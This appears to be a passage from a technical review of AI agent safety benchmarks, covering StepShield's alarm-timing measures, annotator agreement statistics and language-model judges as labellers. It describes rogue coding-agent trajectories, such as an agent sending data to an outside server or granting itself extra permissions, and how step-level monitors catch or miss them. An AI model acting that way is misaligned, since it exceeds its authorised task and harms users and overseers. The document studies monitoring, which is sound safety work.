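Both frameworks stopped nearly all the attacks, but the agent completed twice as many tasks with TS-Flow as with LlamaFirewall. LlamaFirewall also filters inputs with a second model, so the feedback may not explain the whole difference. In a test of a different agent on Agent Security Bench, attacks succeeded 7.0% of the time when the agent received the full analysis and 26.0% when it received only the rating. A benchmark that counts correct verdicts would not detect this difference.

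TS-Bench also leaves out some kinds of danger. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) points out that guards and their benchmarks mainly check for forbidden actions, but an agent can also cause harm by failing to do something it was obliged to do. If a hospital's agent has to warn patients about a recalled drug and never sends the message, every call it makes may be safe, leaving no unsafe step to label.

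Danger can also build up over several calls that are each harmless on their own. *PASTABench* (2026) criticises existing guards for judging each decision separately, which makes such sequences hard to detect. TS-Bench supplies the history but drops AgentDojo calls that change nothing, which removes many of the early steps in these sequences. Reading a user's bank transactions for an attacker changes nothing, but it may be the first step of a theft. Of the 268 unsafe cases that the *StepGuard* guard missed across its five static benchmarks, 47 involved multi-step risk.

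### Measuring when the alarm comes

A monitor that reads a run step by step can raise its first alarm too early or too late. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) measures this timing. Its current version contains 9,429 trajectories of coding agents, which GPT-4o and Claude 3 generated from 127 patterns of security incidents. A trajectory is rogue if the agent departs from its authorised task in a way that causes or risks harm, for example by sending data to an outside server or giving itself extra permissions.

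The training set has 1,278 trajectories, half of them rogue. The test set has 7,935, of which 639 (8.1%) are rogue. The main results come from a separate set of 216 trajectories, half of them rogue, based on incident patterns that weren't used to develop the detectors. Felicia and colleagues use the test set's 8.1% rate to estimate how many alarms would be correct in practice.

Let v be the step at which the violation begins and a the step of the first alarm. The two main timing measures are:

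Early Intervention Rate (EIR) = (rogue trajectories with v ≤ a ≤ v + 3) ÷ (rogue trajectories with any alarm)

Intervention Gap = average of (a − v) over rogue trajectories with any alarm

If the violation begins at step 7, an alarm at any step from 7 to 10 is in time. An alarm at step 11 is late, with a gap of +4. An alarm at step 5 has a gap of −2 and gets no credit because the violation had not begun, but it still counts as a detection in the recall figure.

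Felicia and colleagues tested four detectors. The last column of the table shows EIR times recall, which is the share of all rogue trajectories that each detector caught in time.

| Detector | Recall | Clean trajectories flagged | EIR | Intervention Gap | EIR × recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 | −5.0 | 0.20 |
| 23 categories of fixed constraints | 24.1% | 25.0% | 0.08 | −5.3 | 0.02 |
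| Patterns first, then a judge for unclear steps | 75.9% | 44.4% | 0.40 | −2.7 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1-mini as a judge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 | −0.4 | 0.85 |

The pattern detector flagged 86% of the rogue trajectories, but it also flagged 78% of the clean ones. Its alarms were also poorly timed, with the first coming on average five steps before the violation. Its EIR was 0.23, which doesn't differ significantly from the 0.24 that Felicia and colleagues calculate for an alarm at a random step. With 93 detected trajectories, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 0.32, so the detector could be somewhat better or worse than chance, but an EIR anywhere in that range would be poor.

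The chance level is uncertain. In a 13-step trajectory, which is close to the average length, with a violation at step 7, a random alarm would fall in the four-step window 4 times in 13, or 31% of the time. Felicia and colleagues' formula counts only the steps from the violation onwards, which gives 4 in 7, or 57%. Both are higher than 0.24, and a higher chance level would make the pattern detector's timing look worse.

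The same pattern detector can look good on a third measure, Tokens Saved, which is the share of the text from the violation onwards that an alarm stops the agent from acting on. The detector scored 79%, but the calculation excludes every trajectory in which the alarm came too early, and those are most of the detector's detections.

### What the Early Intervention Rate leaves out

EIR also ignores rogue trajectories that a detector never flags. For example, if detector A flags 10 of 100 rogue trajectories and detector B flags 90, EIR covers only those 10 for A and those 90 for B.

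| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue trajectories flagged | 10 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Flagged in time | 10 | 72 |
| EIR | 10 ÷ 10 = 1.00 | 72 ÷ 90 = 0.80 |
| Recall | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| EIR × recall | 0.10 | 0.72 |

Detector A has a perfect EIR although it misses 90 violations. Felicia and colleagues also define the product of EIR and recall, which they say penalises both missed and late detections, but they omit it from their main table and rank detectors mostly by EIR.

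The choice affects their comparison of language models as judges on the 216 trajectories. The EIR was 0.97 for o4-mini, 0.93 for Claude Opus 4 and 0.89 for GPT-4.1-mini. o4-mini scored highest because it flagged fewer of the 108 rogue trajectories, while the three models caught almost the same number in time (92, 93 and 92, respectively). They differed more in false alarms, with o4-mini flagging 0.9% of the clean trajectories and the other two flagging 5.6% each.

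The published results for a random detector, which flags half of all trajectories at a random step, also show how easily the two measures get mixed up. The detector's EIR should equal the chance level of 0.24, because EIR ignores trajectories that aren't flagged. The table gives 0.12, which is 0.24 multiplied by the detector's recall of 0.5.

Because the benchmark records only the first alarm, EIR also depends on false alarms as well as timing. For example, a detector might recognise every violation immediately but also flag 10% of harmless steps at random. If the violation comes at step 7, the detector has only a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of reaching it without a false alarm, so its EIR is 0.53. A low EIR can therefore mean that a detector doesn't recognise violations, or that it does but raises too many alarms beforehand. Both detectors would interrupt honest work, but a developer would fix them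 differently.

The three-step window is generous for some violations. The judge's EIR was 1.00 for destructive actions such as deleting a database, but an alarm even one step after the deletion would be too late. Lin and colleagues' stricter test requires the guard to step in before the first hazardous action runs. On the 1,278 paired trajectories, which Felicia and colleagues used for most of their further experiments, the judge's EIR was 0.59 with a three-step window and 0.34 with a one-step window.

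The Intervention Gap is an average, so early and late alarms can cancel out. A detector that is five steps early in half its cases and five steps late in the other half has a gap of zero, the same as a detector that is always on time. The judge's average gap of −0.4 is less misleading, because its median gap was zero and only 7% of its alarms came too early.

### Trajectories with a planned violation

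All these measures need a known first rogue step. StepShield sets this step in the generation prompt, which gives the model a task, a violation and the step at which to diverge. A second model checks the result, and people with security experience review the cases where it disagrees. According to the main text, they reviewed every trajectory, but according to the appendix, they reviewed only the flagged cases and a 20% sample of the rest.

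Like the training data of *StepGuard*, StepShield therefore largely leaves out runs in which people could disagree about where the harm begins. Even a small disagreement matters for a timing measure, because it can turn a success into a false alarm. For example, an agent repairing a failed deployment might open a configuration file that contains a password at step 5, try the password on a neighbouring server at step 6, and change that server's settings at step 8. Opening the file may be part of the job, and trying the password may be a reasonable guess or a breach. An alarm at step 6 is in time if the violation began at step 5 or 6, but premature if it began at step 8.

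The generated runs are also short, at 3 to 20 steps, and detection gets harder as they get longer. On the paired trajectories, the judge's EIR fell from 0.71 for runs of 3 to 8 steps to 0.47 for runs of 15 to 20. Agents that work for hours take far more than 20 steps. More context didn't solve the problem, since the judge did best with the five preceding steps (0.59) and slightly worse with the whole history (0.55).

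As with other scripted trajectories, the wording may reveal the violation, especially since each step includes a brief justification. Felicia and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning and tool outputs are cleaner than real logs. The harmless opening of a rogue run also differs from that of its clean partner, whereas the openings in *StepGuard*'s matched examples are identical. The team checked these openings for visible violations, but they could still differ subtly in style.

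The table gives direct evidence that the results depend on how the trajectories were made. It compares the 216 trajectories from new incident patterns with the 1,278 paired ones.

| | New patterns (216) | Paired set (1,278) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: EIR | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Judge: recall | 95.4% | 62% |
| Judge: clean trajectories flagged | 5.6% | 36.4% |
| Pattern detector: EIR | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Pattern detector: clean trajectories flagged | 77.8% | 18.6% |

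The judge caught 85% of the rogue trajectories in time on the new patterns, but only about 37% on the paired set. The ranking by false alarms also reverses completely between the two sets. Felicia and colleagues explain that the paired set comes from the same templates they used to develop the text patterns, which makes its clean trajectories artificially easy for the pattern detector. This explanation is convincing for the pattern detector, but it is less clear why the same templates should make clean trajectories so much harder for a prompted judge that learned nothing from them.

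The comparison with people has a similar problem. Three security engineers reviewed 100 rogue trajectories and reached a joint EIR of 0.92, which Felicia and colleagues compare with the judge's 0.89 to describe its performance as nearly human. But according to their note on the test sets, the engineers reviewed the paired trajectories, where the judge scored 0.59. On that comparison, people were far better at identifying when the violation occurred.

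Felicia and colleagues defend generated data as "a deliberate methodological choice, not a limitation". They argue that real rogue behaviour is too rare for statistical analysis, company logs are confidential, and real incidents don't come with a matching clean run. Deliberately running malicious agents would raise ethical problems. Generating the data also lets researchers control where the violation starts and how many examples each category has. However, the first limitation they list is that the trajectories don't come from live deployments.

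The practical reasons are good, and controlled examples are enough to prove that a detector can have high recall and useless timing. They are weaker support for the broader claim that pattern-based monitors are unsuited to real-time oversight, because they cover only two rule-based detectors and 108 generated violations. It is even less certain that the judge's scores would hold in real use, since they changed so much between two sets of trajectories from the same generation process. Even a small collection of real agent logs would be a useful check, with each violation given a range of plausible starting steps instead of a single one.

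## How far human annotators agree on steps

Recording a single starting step for each violation, or a single label for each sentence, makes sense only if careful readers would mostly choose the same one. Researchers check this by asking several people to label the same steps independently and measuring how often their labels match.

### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement, the share of steps on which two annotators give the same label, can be high for an uninteresting reason. If unsafe steps are rare, two people who nearly always answer "safe" will agree most of the time even if they read carelessly. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure for two annotators, corrects for this:

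κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the raw agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at random, in the same proportions they actually used. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Anna and Ben, who disagreed about every sentence in the earlier example, would get −1.

Suppose Anna and Ben now label 1,000 steps. Each marks 5% of them unsafe, and they agree on 970.

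| | Ben: unsafe | Ben: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: unsafe | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Anna: safe | 15 | 935 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement is 97%, but chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.97 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.68. If each annotator had marked half the steps unsafe and they had disagreed on the same number of steps, 30, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.94.

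The lower kappa reflects a real weakness in the labels. Ben confirms only 35 of the 50 steps that Anna calls unsafe (70%). He would confirm 485 of 500 (97%) if half the steps were unsafe. If a benchmark used Anna's labels as the truth, Ben would get an F1 of 0.70 on the set with 50 unsafe steps. A scorer with the same F1 would match Anna as well as a second human annotator does, so a much higher score might only mean that the scorer had learned her habits.

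Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators. For each step, it uses the share of annotator pairs that chose the same label. If five annotators split 3 to 2, four of their ten pairs agree (three within the majority and one within the minority), so the share is 0.4. The average share over all steps replaces Pₒ in the formula, and Pₑ is calculated from the overall proportions of the labels.

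In their basic forms, both measures treat every disagreement equally, so confusing two ways of carrying out harm counts as much as confusing a harmful sentence with a safe one. Neither measure can detect mistakes that the annotators share.

### The published figures

Kakkar et al. and Felicia et al. both report kappas for people who labelled individual steps. *GuardTrace-VL* (Xiang, Chen et al., 2025) reports one for whole items. Its guard model judges the question, image, reasoning trace and answer together.

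| Source | Unit | Labels | Annotators | Sample | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kakkar and colleagues, first group | Sentence | 16 roles | 4, after a screening test | 359 sentences from 7 traces | 0.74 (Fleiss) |
| Kakkar and colleagues, second group | Sentence | 16 roles | 4, after a screening test | 332 sentences from 6 traces | 0.80 (Fleiss) |
| Felicia and colleagues | Agent's action | Which step begins the violation | 4 of the paper's authors | Flagged trajectories and 20% of the rest | 0.82 (Cohen) |
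| Xiang and colleagues | Question, trace and answer together | Safe, potentially harmful, harmful | 3 safety experts | Items on which three models gave three different labels | 0.74 (Fleiss) |

The HarmThoughts annotators agreed well, given that they had 16 labels to choose from. If their sample had the same mix of labels as the full dataset, chance agreement would be about 21%, and the two kappas would correspond to raw agreement of about 79% and 84% between any two annotators in a group.

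The conditions favoured agreement, though. The screening test concentrated on pairs of labels that are easy to confuse, such as a real warning and an empty disclaimer. Annotators who passed it probably read the definitions as the researchers did, so a less selected group might well have agreed less. The sentences may also have been unusually easy to fit into the scheme. Kakkar and colleagues say they developed the 16 labels by reviewing 691 sentences from 13 traces, the same numbers that the two groups labelled. If these were the same sentences, as seems likely, the kappas measure agreement on the material used to develop the labels.

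However, agreement under the final rules could be higher, because the annotators discussed their disagreements and refined the definitions only after the kappas had been calculated.

An overall kappa is also a poor measure of agreement on rare labels. At the dataset's average rate, 691 sentences would include only about four in which the model overrides a refusal. The annotators could have disagreed about all four without changing the kappa much, even though such sentences are important to detect when monitoring a model.

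StepShield's kappa of 0.82 measures agreement on which step reviewers chose. Trajectories have up to 20 steps, so chance agreement is low, perhaps 10%, and a kappa of 0.82 means that two reviewers chose the same step in roughly five cases out of six. The kappa doesn't show how far apart they were in the other cases. It treats a choice of steps 6 and 7 as the same disagreement as steps 6 and 15, though only the second would greatly change a measure of timing. Cohen's kappa compares two people and there were four reviewers, so the figure is presumably an average over pairs.

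The scripted violations probably made the reviewers' task easier. If the reviewers could see the planned step, the kappa partly measures how often they accepted it. But the sample included every trajectory that the checking model had flagged, so it was harder than average in that respect.

In the separate test, three security engineers who couldn't see the planned steps raised the alarm in time for 89%, 93% and 94% of the violations they each detected. This shows that people can usually find a scripted violation within the three-step window without being told where it is. The engineers may still have chosen different steps, since one could flag step 7 and another step 9 and both would be in time.

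In the *GuardTrace-VL* project, experts first labelled 50 practice items and discussed them until they agreed on a standard. "Harmful" meant detailed guidance for a harmful act. "Potentially harmful" meant a willingness to help without concrete steps, or harmless advice that someone could misuse. Their kappa of 0.74 is high given that three models had each labelled the items differently, and it suggests that cases on which models disagree can still be clear to trained people.

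The figure is weaker evidence of agreement on steps, because two experts can both judge an item harmful from its answer while disagreeing about every passage of the trace. The three experts had also just settled on a shared standard, so the figure measures how consistently they applied that standard rather than how many other people would accept it.

The kappas of 0.74 to 0.82 show that small groups of selected people can apply a written scheme fairly consistently. They can't be used to rank the datasets, because they come from such small, selected groups and from different tasks with different levels of chance agreement.

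### Predicting the answer is a different task

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) report a much lower figure. They gave seven computer science graduate students harmful requests and the complete reasoning traces models wrote in response. The students predicted whether each of 60 traces would lead to a safe or unsafe final answer. One group first received 100 examples with the outcome marked, and the other received only instructions.

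The group with examples reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.29, an F1 of 0.52 and an accuracy of 76%. The group without examples did better on all three, with 0.50, 0.57 and 78%. F1 here treats "safe" as the positive class. Up to 75% of the responses in the study's datasets were unsafe, so a person who always answered "unsafe" might have been right almost as often as the students.

Chan and colleagues suggest that the examples led people to learn superficial patterns. In interviews, some students said they had relied on the length of the trace or on words such as "illegal", and found that neither consistently matched the outcome. If each person learned a different pattern, agreement would fall, though one would normally expect examples to raise it. Each group had only three or four people, so the difference could also be due to who was in each group.

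The students were forecasting an event, so these kappas don't measure agreement on step labels. Two annotators can agree that the sentence "This is illegal, so I shouldn't explain it" in a trace acknowledges a risk, yet make opposite guesses about whether the model will go on to explain it. Researchers can also check whether a forecast was right by looking at what the model did, whereas step labels usually have no such outside check.

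However, the study is relevant to one kind of step label, where "unsafe" means that the step raises the risk of harm. To assign such a label, an annotator has to forecast how the model will continue, and these results suggest that people do this poorly. Some of their errors were avoidable. A linear probe trained on the model's activations for the same 100 examples reached a higher F1 than either group, so the activations carried information that the students didn't extract from the text. For such labels, sampling continuations is probably a better method than asking people.

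### Slips, unclear rules and different values

A kappa doesn't reveal why people disagree, and the right remedy depends on the reason.

A slip is an error that an annotator corrects as soon as someone points it out. For example, a hotel's assistant sends the guest list to an address that differs by one letter from the hotel's own, and an annotator overlooks the letter and labels the call safe. A second or third independent label catches most such slips, and shorter sessions and a display that highlights the recipient help prevent them. Tired annotators are likely to slip more often, and long traces are tiring. One of the students in the study by Chan and colleagues estimated that studying the 100 examples properly would take at least 12 hours.

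Annotators can disagree on a step because the guidelines are unclear. Suppose a model is helping someone plan a burglary and writes, "He should wear gloves so the police can't find his fingerprints." In the HarmThoughts scheme, this could be labelled a workaround for an obstacle or advice on avoiding detection. Two annotators could read the sentence correctly and choose different labels, because the basic definitions allow either.

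The remedy is a more specific rule. Kakkar and colleagues ask whether the obstacle could make the act fail or get the person caught. Under this rule, the sentence about gloves counts as advice on avoiding detection. To distinguish outlining a task from supplying harmful knowledge, they imagine the trace without the sentence. If removing it would leave a gap in the information, the sentence supplies knowledge.

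A precise rule can raise agreement without improving the label. For example, one rule uses words such as "but" and "however" to help distinguish a model that only notes a risk from one that notes it and then overrides it. Annotators could apply this rule consistently and still mislabel a model that overrides the risk in the next sentence. Researchers therefore need to test new rules on new steps and check that the labels still capture what they care about.

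Annotators can disagree about a step because they hold different values. Suppose a mother tells an assistant that her 15-year-old son has stopped going to school and asks what is wrong. The assistant then opens his private messages. Under the guideline, an action is unsafe if it invades someone's privacy without good reason. One annotator thinks a worried parent has good reason, and another thinks a 15-year-old is entitled to private conversations. Both have noticed every detail and understand the rule. A more detailed guideline would end the disagreement only if its writers chose between these views.

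The remedy here is a decision by whoever is responsible for the policy, or a record of the different views. More training could do harm if it simply taught annotators to give the answer the researchers expected.

Researchers can often distinguish slips, unclear guidelines and differences in values by showing annotators each other's labels and reasons. Annotators correct slips immediately, and they stop disagreeing about the guideline once a rule settles the case. Any disagreement that remains is probably about values. It also helps to have annotators label the same steps again some weeks later. An annotator who contradicts her earlier label has probably slipped or found the rule unclear, whereas two annotators who repeat their opposite answers have a more stable disagreement.

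### Evidence from a wider group of people

Testing for differences in values requires more annotators than the step datasets had. A panel of three or four specialists can't show how judgements would differ across a larger or more varied population.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BABELSAFE*, used a broader group of annotators, but to judge queries and responses rather than steps. They derived safety rules from regional AI regulations and built a benchmark in 13 language settings. To check the labels, they recruited online annotators whose first or primary language matched the text. Ten people judged each of 80 sampled items per language, about 1,000 in total. On average, their judgements matched the benchmark's labels 81.6% of the time.

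Nearly one judgement in five therefore differed from the label, even though Zhao and colleagues had already removed the most disputed items. Five language models had assigned the labels, and the benchmark included an item only if at least four of them agreed.

Very different voting patterns could produce this average. Each item might have split the annotators about 8 to 2, which would suggest frequent slips or a persistent minority view. Or the annotators might have been unanimous on every item but rejected the label on about 18% of them, which would suggest that the models' labels were wrong. The design also can't show how different groups judge the same item, because speakers of each language judged only texts in that language. A more useful experiment for steps would show the same trajectories to large groups of people with different backgrounds and record every vote.

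### Four ways to record a 3 to 2 split

Suppose five annotators judge the call that opens the boy's messages, and three label it "unsafe" and two label it "safe". A dataset can record this split in four ways.

| Method | What the dataset records | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Unsafe | The difference between a 3 to 2 split and a unanimous vote |
| Adjudication | The adjudicator's decision, either way | The split, unless the original votes are kept |
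| Vote shares | 60% unsafe, 40% safe | The reasons behind the votes |
| Exclusion | Nothing | The step itself |

The choice changes what a PRM learns. Training on the majority label pushes the PRM's predicted probability that the step is safe towards 0. Training on vote shares pushes it towards 0.4, though a share of votes may not be a sensible probability of safety. If the step is excluded, it has no direct effect on training.

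Majority voting corrects most accidental labelling errors. If each of five annotators independently mislabels 10% of steps, the majority is wrong on fewer than 1% of steps. Close votes are much less reliable. When safe and unsafe steps are equally common, a 3 to 2 majority is right 90% of the time. If only 5% of steps are unsafe and annotators mislabel both kinds equally often, a 3 to 2 majority for "unsafe" is right only 32% of the time, because most such votes come from three annotators mislabelling one of the many safe steps.

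Majority voting works less well when annotators' values differ. If 60% of all suitable annotators would call a step unsafe, a random panel of five would label it unsafe by majority only 68% of the time. Almost one panel in three would give the opposite label, and nothing in the dataset would show that the result depended on who was asked.

**Adjudication** suits unclear guidelines, because the adjudicator can turn a decision into a rule for later cases. It also limits the expense of an adjudicator to the steps that need one. *MR-ALIGN* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses such a procedure for passages of reasoning about factual questions, with models in place of human annotators. Two models each propose up to two labels. The procedure accepts matching sets and fills gaps with labels in which a model had high confidence. A third model decides only if that leaves fewer than two labels.

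When annotators disagree about values, adjudication replaces five opinions with one. That can be legitimate if the adjudicator speaks for the organisation that sets the policy, but it doesn't make the decision more factual. Group discussion has a similar weakness. The researchers who wrote the HarmThoughts definitions took part in the review that settled its labels, and annotators may have deferred to them.

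**Vote shares** preserve the split between annotators, but with five votes they are only a rough estimate. If three of five annotators say "unsafe", the share of the wider population that would say the same could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Vote shares also don't distinguish between sources of disagreement. The two "safe" votes could reflect a considered view about parental authority, or two people could have missed a line.

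A borderline label, like the one in TS-Bench, is different from a record of annotator disagreement. Five people can all agree that a step is borderline, or they can split 3 to 2 on whether it is safe even though each of them finds it clear-cut.

**Exclusion** gives cleaner labels but makes a test easier than real use. The four-out-of-five rule used for *BABELSAFE* would remove this step, although parents will still ask a deployed guard about their children's messages.

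Xiang and colleagues used disputed items to help train a guard model. Three models labelled each item, and the team sorted the items by how far the labels agreed. They first trained the guard on 4,625 unanimous items. They then used 4,950 items with a 2 to 1 vote to train it to prefer the majority's written analysis to the minority's. The final stage used 287 items on which all three models had differed and experts had chosen the better analysis, plus 726 items that the guard had got wrong.

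The guard's average F1 on whole items rose from 90.7 after the first stage to 92.1 after the second and 93.1 after the third. The gains suggest that disputed items are useful for training, but each stage also added more training, which could explain the gains by itself. The team didn't test the same amount of extra training on unanimous items.

### Settling the label or keeping the disagreement

The main argument for one settled label is practical, because a guard has to either let the assistant open the messages or stop it, and users need it to treat similar cases alike. Somebody is also responsible for a safety policy, so polling annotators may be the wrong way to set it. If a company has decided that parents may not read a teenager's messages through its assistant, the two votes for "safe" are mistakes under that policy, even if they are reasonable moral opinions. Annotators also differ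 in expertise. If one security engineer recognises an attack that four other people miss, recording a 20% chance of danger would make poor use of her knowledge.

The main argument for recording disagreement is that a single label hides information that developers could use. A split vote may be a reason for the assistant to ask for confirmation instead of acting or refusing. Majority voting can also discard the votes of the people who understand a danger best. Someone who has lived with a controlling relative may see a risk in the call that the other four annotators don't. Keeping the votes also lets a school and a family app with different policies derive different labels from them, which they couldn't do from a single label.

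Researchers have the most reason to settle on one label when annotators disagree because of slips or unclear rules, since preserving those errors helps nobody, and the most reason to keep the individual votes when annotators disagree over values. But researchers often don't know the source of a disagreement when they collect the labels, so the safest course is to publish a settled label for the stated policy together with the individual votes and, where possible, a short reason for each. Keeping the votes takes almost no extra work because the annotators have already cast them, and it lets researchers report a scorer's results on unanimous and disputed steps separately.

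## Language models as annotators

Collecting several human votes per step is affordable for a few hundred steps but very expensive for the tens of thousands in a typical dataset, so language models assign most step labels. Researchers often argue that a judge model can replace people if it agrees with them as well as they agree with each other. This argument assumes that agreement between people is the right standard, that judge models don't share errors, that the sample used to check them contains hard cases, and that agreement on whole texts also holds for single steps.

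### The evidence for replacing people

*Chain of Risk* compares language models with human annotators most directly. Its two judge models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and three people scored the same 80 texts on the benchmark's 20 safety principles. Each text was a complete reasoning trace or a complete final answer, and a score of 4 or 5 out of 5 counted as unsafe.

| | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person |
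|---|---|---|---|
| Traces: same score | 85.1% | 80.9% | 84.7% |
| Traces: kappa for the unsafe flag | 0.717 | 0.623 | 0.708 |
| Answers: same score | 85.6% | 84.3% | 86.7% |
| Answers: kappa for the unsafe flag | 0.748 | 0.683 | 0.741 |

On every measure, the judges agreed with people more than people agreed with one another. But the sample is small. If half of the texts were traces, the figures for traces come from about 40 texts, and the 20 scores for each text aren't independent. Many of the scores are also trivial to assign, such as whether a trace on lock-picking threatens the environment.

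Suppose only three of the 20 principles are relevant to each text. If two annotators score the other 17 as safe and each toss a coin for every relevant flag, they would still agree on 92.5% of all flags and reach a kappa of 0.46. Easy scores inflate the figures for both judges and people, so the judges' lead may be real, but the absolute values exaggerate how well anyone agrees on the scores that need judgement.

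*SafeRBench* comes closer to step level because it uses GPT-4o to label passages of a trace by their intent. Thirty-five annotators, all with or studying for at least a bachelor's degree, each answered 100 questions, 20 of them about passages. On the passage questions, they chose GPT-4o's label 89.4% of the time (626 of 700 answers). In a second test, three experts independently divided 200 traces into passages and labelled them. GPT-4o matched their consensus label 89.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.845.

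This is good evidence that a model can apply a six-label scheme to parts of a trace. However, *SafeRBench* doesn't report how well the experts agreed with one another before they reached a consensus, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o was as consistent as they were. Agreement on the risk of final answers was even higher, at 98.9%, but annotators were asked to compare the severity of two texts. A judge that rated every answer one level too low would still put them in the right order and pass this test.

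Wu and colleagues ran the largest check, on a benchmark whose labels come mainly from a vote of three models. People relabelled 1,000 randomly chosen items, and their labels agreed with the benchmark's at a kappa of 0.84. Each item was again a whole prompt, trace or answer. The annotators also had to name the type of attack and the category of risk, and the single published kappa doesn't show how well they agreed with the models on traces.

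If the kappa for traces were also 0.84, people would reject about 8% of the trace labels. The best guard model in that benchmark disagreed with the labels on about 15% of traces, so those rejected labels could account for a substantial part of its apparent errors.

### Why human agreement is the wrong ceiling

Suppose people label 80% of steps correctly as safe or unsafe and make independent mistakes. Two people then agree on 68% of steps. A judge that is also right 80% of the time agrees with a person equally often, so it passes the usual test of matching the agreement between people. A majority vote of three people is right about 90% of the time, so this judge could replace one annotator but not a panel of three. A perfect judge would agree with each person on 80% of steps, which is above the supposed ceiling of 68% set by agreement between people.

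A model can also pass the test more easily when the human annotators do badly for avoidable reasons. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) gave three people and three models the same long definitions and had them classify the user's intent in 392 conversations. For non-violent crime, the people disagreed among themselves on 30.1% of conversations and the models on 8.4%. Both authors work for Cisco, which sells AI security products.

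Berlin and Swanda then examined 91 cases in which most people and most models had given opposite answers. People had often put a conversation in a related category, such as financial harm, without also marking it as non-violent crime, although both could apply. The models had answered a separate yes-or-no question for each category. Asking people the same separate questions might have removed much of their disagreement. For harassment, the models' advantage was only two or three conversations.

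People can also agree with each other far more often than automatic judges agree with them. In a study that wasn't about safety, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested whether models depend on their written reasoning. They inserted an error into one step and let the model continue. A keyword rule and Claude Haiku then labelled each continuation by whether the model ignored the error, corrected it or followed it to a wrong answer. Two people labelled 500 continuations without seeing the automatic labels and agreed on 97.4%. The automatic labels matched their consensus on only 76.0%.

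It also matters which people a judge agrees with. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, analysed 350 conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. In one, the user insisted that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the model answered kindly and changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials judged this response unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. A judge's label can match only one group's view, and a dataset labelled only by that judge doesn't record the disagreement.

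### Errors that judges share

Like consensus filtering, a panel of judges helps only if its members make different mistakes. The table compares two invented panels of three judges. Every judge correctly labels 90% of steps as safe or unsafe.

| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| All three judges agree | 73% of steps | 100% of steps |
| The majority is right | 97.2% | 90% |
| All three are wrong | 0.1% | 10% |

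The panel with perfect agreement is the less accurate of the two, so high agreement between judges is weak evidence that their labels are correct, especially if the judges come from the same company or were trained on similar data.

*Chain of Risk* allows a rough test for errors that the judges share but people don't. If each score were the true severity plus independent noise, the judge–person correlation would be the geometric mean of the judge–judge and person–person correlations. Errors shared only by the judges would raise the judge–judge correlation and leave the judge–person correlation below that mean. For traces, the judge–judge correlation is 0.780 and the person–person correlation is 0.742, which gives a mean of 0.761. The judge–person correlation is higher, at 0.799, so there is no sign that the two judges, which come from different companies, share such errors. The sample is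 too small to rule them out, and the test can't detect errors that judges and people have in common.

Models also sometimes disagree with each other. Oesterling and colleagues had five models (GPT-4o, its smaller version and three small Qwen models) label responses about drugs and weapons from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. Every pair of models gave conflicting labels on 10% to 20% of the responses. The models were given no detailed guidelines, and newer models with better instructions would probably agree more. Even so, a developer who relies on one model's labels is adopting that model's unwritten safety policy, and a different model could have labelled a tenth or more of the responses differently.

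Oesterling and colleagues fit a simple model to each annotator's labels to find out what such disagreements are about. GPT-4o first lists the safety-related concepts in the texts, such as ammunition, and the team merges them into a set of 483. Each annotator's model classifies a text as unsafe if it contains certain concepts or combinations of them, which shows which concepts matter to that annotator. On the BeaverTails responses, these models reproduced 71% to 83% of the LLM annotators' labels. In a controlled test, the team told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the method recovered the difference from the labels alone.

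Comparing two annotators in this way can't reveal a mistake that both of them make. Procedures that send only selected items to people have the same limitation. In the *GuardTrace-VL* project and the benchmark of Wu and colleagues, a mistake that all three models made would normally have passed without human review. Checking disputed items corrects labels efficiently, but it gives almost no information about how many undisputed labels are wrong.

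### Hard cases and small units

Agreement depends heavily on the share of doubtful steps in the sample. A judge that matches people on 98% of clear steps and 60% of doubtful ones has an overall agreement of 96% if 5% of the sample is doubtful, but 87% if 30% is. This may explain part of the gap between two of the studies above. In the BeaverTails test, where all the responses were about drugs and weapons, the models conflicted on 10% to 20% of them. Berlin and Swanda used newer models and ordinary ChatGPT conversations, most of which are harmless, and found conflicts in 0.2% to 6.6% of cases even with one-paragraph definitions.

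*Chain of Risk* balanced its 80 texts across different kinds of failure, such as an unsafe trace followed by a safe answer. This is better than a random sample, which would contain few such cases. But the judges' scores define the kinds of failure, so any harmful texts the judges missed would be among those they considered safe. If texts considered safe made up a quarter of the sample, only 20 texts could have exposed such misses. If 5% of the texts a judge passed were harmful, there would be a 36% chance that a sample of 20 included none of the harmful ones.

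Small biases in the judges can also matter. *Chain of Risk* reports that traces are less safe than answers for all 15 models it tested, but the average differences are only 0.002 to 0.028 points on a five-point scale. A slight tendency among judges to rate reasoning as less safe because it discusses the harmful request at length could alone produce differences of this size. A correlation would not reveal such a bias, and 80 texts are too few to measure it.

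Agreement on coarse labels may also hide disagreement on fine ones. Jia and Mu's automatic labels matched the human consensus on 76.0% of continuations when they used all three labels, and on 96.2% when they asked only whether the model had followed the inserted error. The coarse question is easier partly because following the error leads to a wrong final answer, which can be checked against an answer key. Distinguishing a model that ignores an error from one that corrects it requires reading the text.

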